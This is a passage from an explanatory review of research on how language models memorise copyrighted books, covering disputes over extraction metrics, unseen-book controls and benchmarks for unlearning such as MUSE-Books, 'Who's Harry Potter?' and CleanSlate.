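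Cooper also argues that the prompts may have supplied the wording, since their summaries name the characters and describe events in their original order. Liu and colleagues discard any run of five words that also occurs in the prompt, but a model can assemble a matching run from words scattered through the prompt. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to be in the book. All eight words count as memorised because no run of five appears in the summary.

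Running the procedure on unseen books would show how much these two problems matter, and Cooper faults the paper for not doing so. Cost was probably not the obstacle. Cooper estimates that the outputs for all 81 books cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o, or about $140 per book. Ten unseen books would have added roughly $1,400 for that model.

As another kind of control, Liu and colleagues altered the models in a different way, which they expected to release almost no memorised text. They describe the result as near-zero extraction, but GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before any alteration, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. Cooper points out that the paper can't treat 19.4% as close to zero in a control if it treats the same score as a fifth of a book in the main results.

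### What the later version answers

In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues estimate how high coverage would be by chance. For each of the 30 books in the first experiment, they picked three unrelated books at random. They compared each pair of books directly, then compared the first book with the altered models' outputs for the second.

| Text compared with the book | Average coverage |
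|---|---|
| An unrelated book | 0.9% |
| Outputs for an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| Outputs for the book itself, first experiment | 35.2% |
| Outputs for the book itself, second experiment | 48.5% |

Generating 100 outputs per passage probably explains much of the jump from 0.9% to 11.1%. This check largely answers the objection about common phrases. If ordinary English accounts for about 11 percentage points, it can't explain a score of 85% or most of an average of 48.5%, but it could account for about half of a score of 20%.

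The check doesn't resolve the objection that prompts in the main experiments could have given away the wording of the book being scored. The outputs in the second row came from summaries of a different book, with different characters and events, so those prompts could hardly have done so. The models had also seen the scored books, so some of the 11.1% could be real memorisation, if a model recited one book when asked about another.

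Liu and colleagues tested separately whether the summaries in their prompts explained the matches. On average, a summary contained about 20% of the passage's content words and 57% of its names. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, they found almost no correlation (−0.04 to 0.08) between how revealing a summary was and the length of the passage's longest match. This is good evidence that the summaries didn't produce the long matches, which Cooper never disputed, but much weaker evidence about how many five-word runs they helped to produce.

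The closest thing to an estimate of the prompts' effect is the result for *The Handmaid's Tale* in the paper's other control, where the summaries did describe the book being scored. Coverage was 19.4% for GPT-4o, 20.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that must be genuine memorisation, because DeepSeek and Gemini produced matches of 90 and 64 words respectively, and the result is for only one novel. Still, it suggests that the floor for a book with a revealing summary could be well above 11%.

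Two other findings show that the coverage figures contain a real signal, though the second is weaker evidence than it seems. Coverage was higher for books with more Goodreads ratings (rank correlation 0.70), as expected if models memorise popular books more. The three models' scores were also closely correlated across books, at 0.90 or above. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, but all three models received the same summaries, so revealing summaries would also have raised their scores together.

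The later version also breaks its results down by length of match, which Cooper had criticised the paper for leaving out. This is an improvement because readers can set aside the short matches and rely on the long ones. The longest matches exceed 460 words, and neither chance nor a summary can plausibly account for them. The highest coverage figures probably reflect a lot of memorisation, but we can't know how much until the same procedure is run on novels the models have never seen, using summaries of those same novels.

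Even if the 85% figure were correct, it would not mean that a user could read the book this way. Cooper notes that the matching fragments are scattered among other text and may be out of order, so a user would need a copy of the original to put them together.

### Unseen books in two other studies

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) used 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which O'Reilly founded. They asked OpenAI's models to pick out the real passage among paraphrases, and compared results for books published before and after the training cutoff. On paywalled text, GPT-4o's success rate separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82.

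A model might do worse on newer technical books simply because they cover newer topics. As a check, the study also tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff, which did no better than guessing. If the dates alone were enough to identify the books, the smaller model should have benefited too. However, it may have been too weak to use that clue, so the comparison is helpful but not conclusive.

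Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial models from 2025 and used a single novel published after the training cutoffs as their negative control. One book can expose a badly broken test, but the lowest false-alarm rate it can establish is 1/2. This matters less here than for Liu and colleagues, because Ahmed and colleagues counted only long, nearly exact stretches of text, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance.

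### Changing the model instead of the book

Researchers can also run the same passages through a second model whose training data did not include copyrighted books. If both models give a passage from *The Da Vinci Code* a similar probability, the passage is probably just easy to predict, but if only the first model gives it a high probability, memorisation is the likelier explanation. Because the text is identical, researchers don't need to find a new book by the same author or account for differences in age and style. The method would even work for Sherlock Holmes if the second model had not been trained on Conan Doyle.

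Cooper calls comparison with a second model a weaker alternative to using unseen books, and says it is difficult to apply to the largest commercial models. The second model has to resemble the first in everything except the books, and outsiders can't train a copy of GPT-4o with a few novels removed. A smaller or less capable model gives lower probabilities to nearly all prose, so a gap between the two models' probabilities may have nothing to do with memorisation. Hubble's pairs of models, one trained with the inserted passages and one without, avoid this problem, but only because the same team trained both.

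Several comparison models are better than one, but their number limits how low a false-alarm rate they can show. Cooper and colleagues point out that even 256 models trained without a text can't show a rate below about 0.4% by ranking alone. Earlier researchers reported lower rates by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, so their results depend on how accurate that assumption is.

Unseen books also help when comparing two models. Suppose the first model gives passages from an old novel a far higher probability than the second does. Researchers could then run both on a novel that neither has seen. If the gap is just as large there, the first model is better at predicting fiction. If the gap nearly disappears, the difference on the old novel is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

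## How are book collections used to test unlearning?

A test of unlearning measures a model before and after someone tries to remove a book from it. A low score afterwards does not prove that the book has been removed, since a model that can no longer produce sensible English would also fail to recite *Harry Potter*. Researchers therefore need other texts, and preferably a second model, for comparison.

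### Forget, retain and holdout sets

The standard design has a forget set (the texts to remove), a retain set (the texts on which the model should behave as before) and a holdout set (texts similar to the forget set that the model has never seen). The holdout set shows how the model treats unfamiliar writing of the same kind.

The second model learns the retain set but never sees the forget set. If unlearning has worked, the two models should behave alike on all three groups. Retraining from scratch costs too much, so benchmarks can instead use fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. Researchers start with a model that has not seen the books, then fine-tune one copy on both sets and another on only the retain set. They then try to remove the forget set from the first copy and compare the result with the second.

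### MUSE-Books

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, applied this design to the *Harry Potter* novels. They started from ICLM 7B, a research model whose original training data did not include the books, and divided the texts as follows:

| Set | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | *Harry Potter* novels | 1.1 million |
| Holdout | Other text from the novels | 0.6 million |
| Retain, for testing | Pages from a *Harry Potter* fan wiki | 0.5 million |
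| Retain, for training | Other pages from the same wiki | 0.2 million |

Unlearning methods may train on the last group to protect the model's other abilities. This group is separate from the test pages so that a method cannot score well just by training on them. The fan wiki makes the task realistic because an author who wants the novels removed cannot claim everything fans have written about them, so the model should still know the characters and spells.

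The benchmark gives each model four scores:

- **Wording.** The model continues passages from the forget set, and ROUGE-L (here from 0 to 100) measures how closely its text follows the original.
- **Book facts.** The model answers questions about the novels. GPT-4o wrote them from excerpts, and the researchers discarded any question whose answer did not appear word for word in its excerpt.
- **Wiki facts.** The model answers the same kind of question about the fan wiki.
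- **Leakage.** A membership test tries to tell the forget set from the holdout set.

For the leakage score, Lee and colleagues calculate how often a random forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout passage, judging by the probabilities of the tokens. This is an AUC, but it runs the opposite way from those in earlier sections, so 0 means that every forget passage looks more familiar. They compare it with the AUC of the model that never saw the novels:

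leakage = (AUC after unlearning − AUC without the novels) / (AUC without the novels)

If the AUC is 0.5 for a model trained without the novels and 0.2 after unlearning, leakage is −60%, and the unlearned model still shows signs of having been trained on the novels. If the AUC after unlearning is 0.8, leakage is +60%. The novels are then less predictable to the model than text it has never seen, which also reveals that someone tried to remove them. Lee and colleagues accept leakage between −5% and 5%.

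They tested eight methods. The table shows three of them.

| Model (2024) | Wording | Book facts | Leakage | Wiki facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Never taught the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | −25.0% | 0 |
| NPO with a constraint | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |

The goal is to match the scores in the second row rather than reach zero. A model that never saw the novels still scores 14.3 on wording, because any two English passages have some words in the same order. Gradient ascent, which reverses normal training so that the forget text becomes less probable, scored 0 only because it damaged the model so badly that the model could no longer answer questions about the wiki either.

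NPO (negative preference optimisation) also makes the text less probable, but its effect weakens as the probability falls. With a constraint that kept the model's predictions on wiki pages close to the original ones, NPO came close to the goal for wording and book facts, but the wiki score fell by a third. The task-vector method had almost no effect. It trains a copy of the model further on the novels, records how the weights change and moves the original weights the opposite way.

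None of the eight methods brought leakage within 5%, but the leakage score is hard to interpret for these books. The model could reproduce nearly all of the forget set before unlearning, so its leakage should have been close to −100%, as it was for the news articles in the same benchmark. One possible reason it was weaker is that the holdout text comes from the same series, so a model that has learned the rest of the series may predict that text well too.

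### Scores from 2026

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer method on the same novels and base model. Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much weight each earlier token has in predicting the next one. Smoothing attention, which means making these weights more even, weakens the model's recall of facts more than its grammar. The researchers smoothed the attention in a copy of the model and trained the original to imitate that copy on the forget set.

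| Model (2026) | Wording | Book facts | Leakage | Wiki facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 47.1 | −57.3% | 69.1 |
| Never taught the novels | 14.4 | 30.3 | 0% | 68.7 |
| NPO with a constraint | 54.4 | 36.7 | −54.6% | 61.4 |
| SimNPO with a constraint | 13.1 | 46.9 | −41.7% | 68.1 |
| Attention smoothing with a constraint | 5.3 | 28.6 | −51.0% | 62.5 |

Attention smoothing came close to the goal for book facts, kept 90% of the wiki score and hardly changed leakage. Its wording score is well below 14.4, the score of a model never trained on the novels, so the smoothed model reproduces less of their wording than that model does.

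SimNPO, a variant of NPO, almost met the target for verbatim recall but left the model's knowledge of the story intact. The benchmark counts retaining that knowledge as a failure, though it may be the better outcome for copyright.

NPO cut the wording score to 17.0 and the wiki score to 44.6 in the 2024 paper, but those scores were much higher in the 2026 paper, at 54.4 and 61.4. The two teams probably used different settings or stopped training at different points, so scores from separate papers cannot be used to rank the methods. Small differences within one paper also mean little. For example, in the 2024 results, the 95% confidence interval for the book-facts score of the model that never saw the novels runs from 22.1 to 35.7.

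A model can keep high wiki scores and still lose other abilities. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, reports a method that reduced factual recall on MUSE without a dramatic loss on its retain set, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Klochkov concludes that MUSE's measures may not be enough to judge methods claimed to remove knowledge.

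### One series by one author

A good result on MUSE-Books shows that a method can remove one series from one model. It is weak evidence about novels in general, because the effective sample size is about one, however many passages the researchers test.

*Harry Potter* is also an unusual case. Its invented names and terms make it easy to find the words that belong to the story, while a realistic novel has few of these. Because the book is famous, similar text may also appear on Wikipedia and social media, so *LUME*, another unlearning benchmark, uses short synthetic novels instead. If a model answers a question about the plot of *Harry Potter* after unlearning, it may have learned the answer from a page that the unlearning did not target.

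Other studies use the same series. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) divides it into 500 documents to test a method on Llama 2 7B. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses all seven novels and has a better comparison. Its researchers trained one model with 1 billion weights from scratch on web text and the novels, and another of the same size on the web text alone. This avoids the shortcut of fine-tuning, though the models are small and the web text may quote the novels. Even if all these methods worked, the tests would only show that they work on one author's books.

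### "Who's Harry Potter?" and later tests

Testing unlearning on books goes back to *Who's Harry Potter?*, in which Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had learned about them in its original training.

In "Who's Harry Potter?", Eldan and Russinovich decided against gradient ascent. If a character says "My name is Harry", gradient ascent would lower the probability of "Harry", which would mostly damage the model's understanding of "my name is". They instead wanted to teach the model what it would have written if it had never seen the Harry Potter novels, and they estimated this in two ways.

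They trained a copy of the model further on the novels to find the words typical of the books. A model gives each token a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities. Tokens whose scores rise after the extra training receive a penalty:

generic score = original score − 5 × (rise after extra training)

In an invented example, the original model has to name Harry's friend and gives "Ron" a score of 9, "Hermione" 8 and "Sarah" 5. Extra training raises "Ron" to 10 and "Hermione" to 9 but leaves "Sarah" at 5. The formula then gives generic scores of 4, 3 and 5, so "Sarah" has the highest score. The formula fails if the extra training raises only "Hermione", because "Ron" then keeps the highest score.

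To deal with such cases, they also used GPT-4 to help build a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions with neutral replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They recorded how the model continued the neutral version of the text and trained it to continue the original the same way.

The final fine-tuning took about one GPU hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the model's original training. The new model completed a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon". Eldan and Russinovich used 300 prompts to measure familiarity with the books, counting completions that revealed their details or typical themes. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks dropped only slightly.

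Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then tested the published model more thoroughly. They confirmed a large fall in familiarity, 77% by their measurement, which persisted when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. But the model answered trivia questions about the novels roughly as well as the original did, and the correct answers to easy questions could be recovered just as well from its internal activations. The researchers also got round the unlearning in several ways and recovered more knowledge than the standard prompts had shown.

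Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score overstated how well the method worked. A high score requires words specific to *Harry Potter*, which are the words the training teaches the model to avoid. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simplified version of the method, which cut the wording score from 99.8 to 18.0 but the book-facts score only from 59.4 to 55.7.

Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their prompts might miss remaining knowledge, and they released the model so that others could look for it. Their familiarity scores are also a poor measure of exact copying, since a model can omit the name "Hogwarts" in answers to short prompts and still continue a long passage word for word.

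### Books taught just before the test

Lee and colleagues taught their model the novels shortly before removing them, whereas Llama 2 had picked up its knowledge of *Harry Potter* during its original training. There are several reasons why success with newly taught books may not carry over to books memorised in original training:

- Researchers know exactly which text they taught, so the forget set is complete. In original training, a novel may also appear as other editions, excerpts and quotations.
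- Fine-tuning is short and recent, and a method may only have to reverse that last stage.
- A newly taught model may recite almost everything, as in MUSE-Books. Ordinary models have usually memorised some passages of a book and not others.

If a model learned the books in its original training, however, retraining it without them for comparison is too expensive. Researchers can see that its scores have fallen after unlearning, but not how far they should have fallen. *Hubble* provides this comparison for short texts, using pairs of models trained with and without inserted passages.

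Direct evidence for a difference is limited. Eldan and Russinovich also taught the novels to Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model, and then removed them. They report results very similar to those for Llama 2.

### Removing one book after another

A developer would probably receive removal requests over several years, and each removal changes the model again. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* tests this situation by removing one book at a time. The researchers fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on ten Project Gutenberg books. They removed the most popular ones, *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, *Pride and Prejudice* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, at steps one, five and eight, and drew the others at random.

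Their method builds on task vectors. If w is the set of weights before a step and w′ is the set after further training on the book, the new weights are:

w − (w′ − w) = 2w − w′

If the extra training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, unlearning lowers it to 0.47. To limit the damage, the method changes only the weights that matter most for the book. It also mixes in prompts paired with mismatched continuations from elsewhere in the book. Each later step starts from the previous step's weights, so damage can build up.

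At each step, the researchers gave the model 100 tokens from a passage and compared its continuation with the next 100. They did this for the book just removed, all the books removed earlier and 200 passages from 100 other Gutenberg books. The earlier books show whether forgotten text comes back, and the other books show whether the model has lost text it was allowed to keep. The researchers also used two general tests, MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, to check the model's other abilities.

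The new method balanced forgetting and general ability better than the alternatives, including NPO. The researchers removed all ten books from Llama but stopped at the sixth on Mistral, because many methods had collapsed by then. Neither an instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text nor a filter that blocks exact runs of words prevented copying.

These results are only partly about newly taught books. The best-known of the ten were probably also in both models' original training data, perhaps many times, so fine-tuning would have reinforced text the models had already memorised.

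### What a public-domain retain set can detect

Public-domain books are a natural choice for a retain set because anyone may copy them. A model that could recite a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* before unlearning should still be able to do so afterwards.

A retain set can reveal lost recall only for books that the model could recite before unlearning. Taking 200 passages from 100 books gives a good spread, but most Gutenberg books are little known and models have memorised very little of them. If the model could recite only four of the 200 passages (2%) before unlearning, losing two of them could be chance. The average overlap score would hardly change, because it comes mostly from common words. A retain set like this can show that a model has started to write nonsense, but it is poor at detecting a partial loss of recall. A few heavily memorised classics would detect such a loss better.

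Tests that use old books can also miss damage to a model's handling of modern ones. Removing *Harry Potter* could make a model worse at continuing or discussing other recent fantasy novels, which have similar settings, plots and language, without changing its recall of *Moby-Dick*. In the Llama 2 experiment, Lynch and colleagues found that the model had become less familiar with two related subjects, English mythology and the production of the *Harry Potter* films.

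A retain set should therefore include texts similar to the forget set as well as classics. For a fantasy series, it could contain reviews and summaries of similar novels. Researchers could also measure how well the model predicts new fantasy novels that were not in its training data, like the books Cooper and colleagues use to set thresholds. If the model predicts these novels much worse after unlearning, then unlearning has removed more than the target author's text.

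### Blocking the wording and keeping the meaning

Some researchers no longer try to make the model behave as if it had never seen a book. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, want it to know who Harry Potter is and answer questions about him without reciting the novels. (Their method is unrelated to the one in *OBLIVIATE*, despite the name.)

The method resembles Goldfish loss, which the developers of Apertus used during training, but it works on finished models:

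1. Select a token at regular intervals in the memorised text. In the experiments, one token follows every five that stay unchanged.
2. At each selected position, take the model's ten likeliest tokens and remove the top one, which is the next word of the book.
3. Train the model to choose among the other nine in proportion to their original probabilities.
4. Train it to keep its original predictions at all the other positions.

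If the book has "pointing" at a selected position, the method trains the model to favour the token it had ranked second. After a few such changes, the model's text diverges from the original. The method skips any token with a probability of 100%, because the model then has no plausible alternative.

Russinovich and Salem tested four models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models to recite ten synthetic articles of about 380 words each. They also used excerpts from nine old classics and the first *Harry Potter* novel, all of which the models had seen in their original training. After unlearning, the longest match with the original text fell from more than 360 words to four or five for the articles, and to between two and five for the books. They call this measure the longest common subsequence, which would allow gaps between matching words. Unrelated English passages usually share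 more than five words in the same order, so the figures probably refer to unbroken runs.

The method therefore worked on text from original training as well as on newly taught text, but only ten excerpts came from books. General benchmark scores stayed within about 1% of their original values, but those benchmarks test reasoning and general knowledge, so they cannot show whether a model can still recount the plot of *Treasure Island*. The researchers limit their claim to ordinary use and accept that a determined user might still obtain the text.

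### Finding every passage that supports a work

All these tests give the method the text it should remove. In practice, an author would name a book, and the developer would have to find the relevant training data. *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, from August 2026, makes this search part of the test. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, and 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025.

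The text of a well-known work is scattered across many documents in a training corpus. In one set of training data for OLMo 3, a 2025 model family, matching runs of five or more words together covered 94% of the lyrics of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up". These matches came from at least 147 documents. The researchers found words from the song in places such as a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. The median work in CleanSlate has matches in 119 documents.

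Deleting every copy of a work from a corpus can leave some of its text behind, because the work may quote older sources. A song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so a corpus collected before the song's release already contained about a fifth of the song in runs of at least seven words.

The researchers moved a window over each work 10 characters at a time, using 100 characters as the prompt and 100 as the target. They counted a passage as extractable at the same 0.1% threshold as in the 200-book study, but these targets reach it more easily because they are only about 22 tokens long. Repetitive lyrics can also reach the threshold without being memorised. For example, two models gave high probabilities to parts of a chorus from a song released after their training. Setting the threshold using unseen songs would reduce such false positives.

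For five of the six models, the researchers drew 50 works from those with at least 5% extractable passages. Only 38 works reached that level for the smaller OLMo 3 model, so its request contains 38. They then chose the forget set in four ways:

- a keyword search of a sample of OLMo 3's web data
- a keyword search of the data used in a later stage of OLMo 3's training
- a search for exact matches in that later data
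- the test passages themselves, which no developer would have in practice and which show the best that a search could hope for

The table gives averages over six models from 2024 and 2025, all unlearned with SimNPO. A passage counts as lost if it is no longer extractable.

| Forget set | Requested passages lost | Other works' passages lost | Questions about the works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
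| Keyword search, web data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Keyword search, later data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Exact-match search, later data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Test passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 points | −5.5 points |

With all three searches, the models lost a larger share of the works nobody had asked to remove than of the requested ones. Using the test passages removed nearly all the requested text, but also 86% of the rest. Results varied widely around these averages. With the searches, Llama 3.1 8B lost 17–29% of the requested passages and 51–56% of the others. Only the two largest models lost more of the requested text with every search, by 8 to 12 percentage points for OLMo 3 32B and by less than 3 for Gemma 3 12B.

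The searches may have missed a lot because they covered OLMo 3's training data, but four of the six models come from other developers. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the smaller OLMo 3 model lost less than 2% of the requested passages.

### The same forget set with other methods

The unlearning method made an even bigger difference. The next table covers three of the models. Each pair of figures gives the share of requested passages lost, then the share of other works' passages lost.

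| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, web data | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Keyword search, later data | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact-match search, later data | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| Test passages | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

UNDIAL, which trains the model to give the true next token a much lower score, removed most of the requested text even with search-based forget sets. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set, removed less and often seriously damaged the model. With the search-based forget sets, general test scores fell by an average of 13 to 21 points.

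However, part of SimNPO's weakness could come from its milder settings. It used one pass over the forget set and gave it an eighth of the retain set's weight, while UNDIAL used two passes and equal weights.

UNDIAL, when used with the test passages, removed all the requested text. General test scores were unchanged on average, and scores on questions about the works fell by only 2.6 points, but the models also lost 84% of the extractable passages from other works. A benchmark without those other works would have missed this loss and made the method look almost ideal.

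Some of that loss may not be harmful. CleanSlate counts it as damage when a model can no longer recite a copyrighted song that nobody asked to remove, but the song's publisher probably wouldn't want the model to recite it anyway. Losing the text of public-domain books is easier to call damage. Reporting copyrighted and public-domain works separately would show how much of the lost text people were free to copy.

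### How much CleanSlate shows about books

The researchers also split the SimNPO results by type of work:

| Forget set | Books, requested | Books, other | Songs, requested | Songs, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, web data | 8.0% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| Keyword search, later data | 18.6% | 31.3% | 19.5% | 26.7% |
| Exact-match search, later data | 26.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 27.4% |
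| Test passages | 99.1% | 66.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

When the test passages were the forget set, unlearning caused smaller drops on other books than on other songs. The researchers attribute this to the choruses and stock phrases that songs share.

They warn that a request for 50 works contains only one or two books on average, so the figures for books are based on very few works. Long books seem to be even rarer, judging by the number of passages. At one passage every 10 characters, *The Great Gatsby* would have about 27,000 passages. For four of the six models, each request has only 8,000 to 10,200 passages in total, so none of those requests can contain a novel as long as *Gatsby*.

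CleanSlate is therefore strong evidence about songs but only weak evidence about novels. An unlearning request containing only books would be a better test for novels. The collection has 50 books, so researchers could have the model unlearn ten at a time and use the other 40 to check for damage, if the model had memorised enough of them.

### Style after unlearning

A model that no longer copies a book's sentences may still imitate its narrator, plot or characters. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tested for this because copyright infringement under EU law does not require word-for-word copying. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature and then used NPO to remove it. They used a language model to compare texts on features such as writing style, narrative voice, character, plot and setting, and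 to assess possible legal exceptions, such as parody and quotation.

Fine-tuning made the models' writing more similar to the books on every feature relevant to infringement. Unlearning reduced the similarity substantially but left traces of the books' style that a test of exact copying alone would have missed.

Some of the remaining similarity may not come from training on the books. Chat models already showed some stylistic similarity before they were fine-tuned on the Dutch texts, perhaps because much fiction shares the same conventions. Scores should therefore be compared with those of the model before fine-tuning, not with zero. Scharrenberg and Sun also caution that legal experts still need to check how the automated scores relate to infringement.
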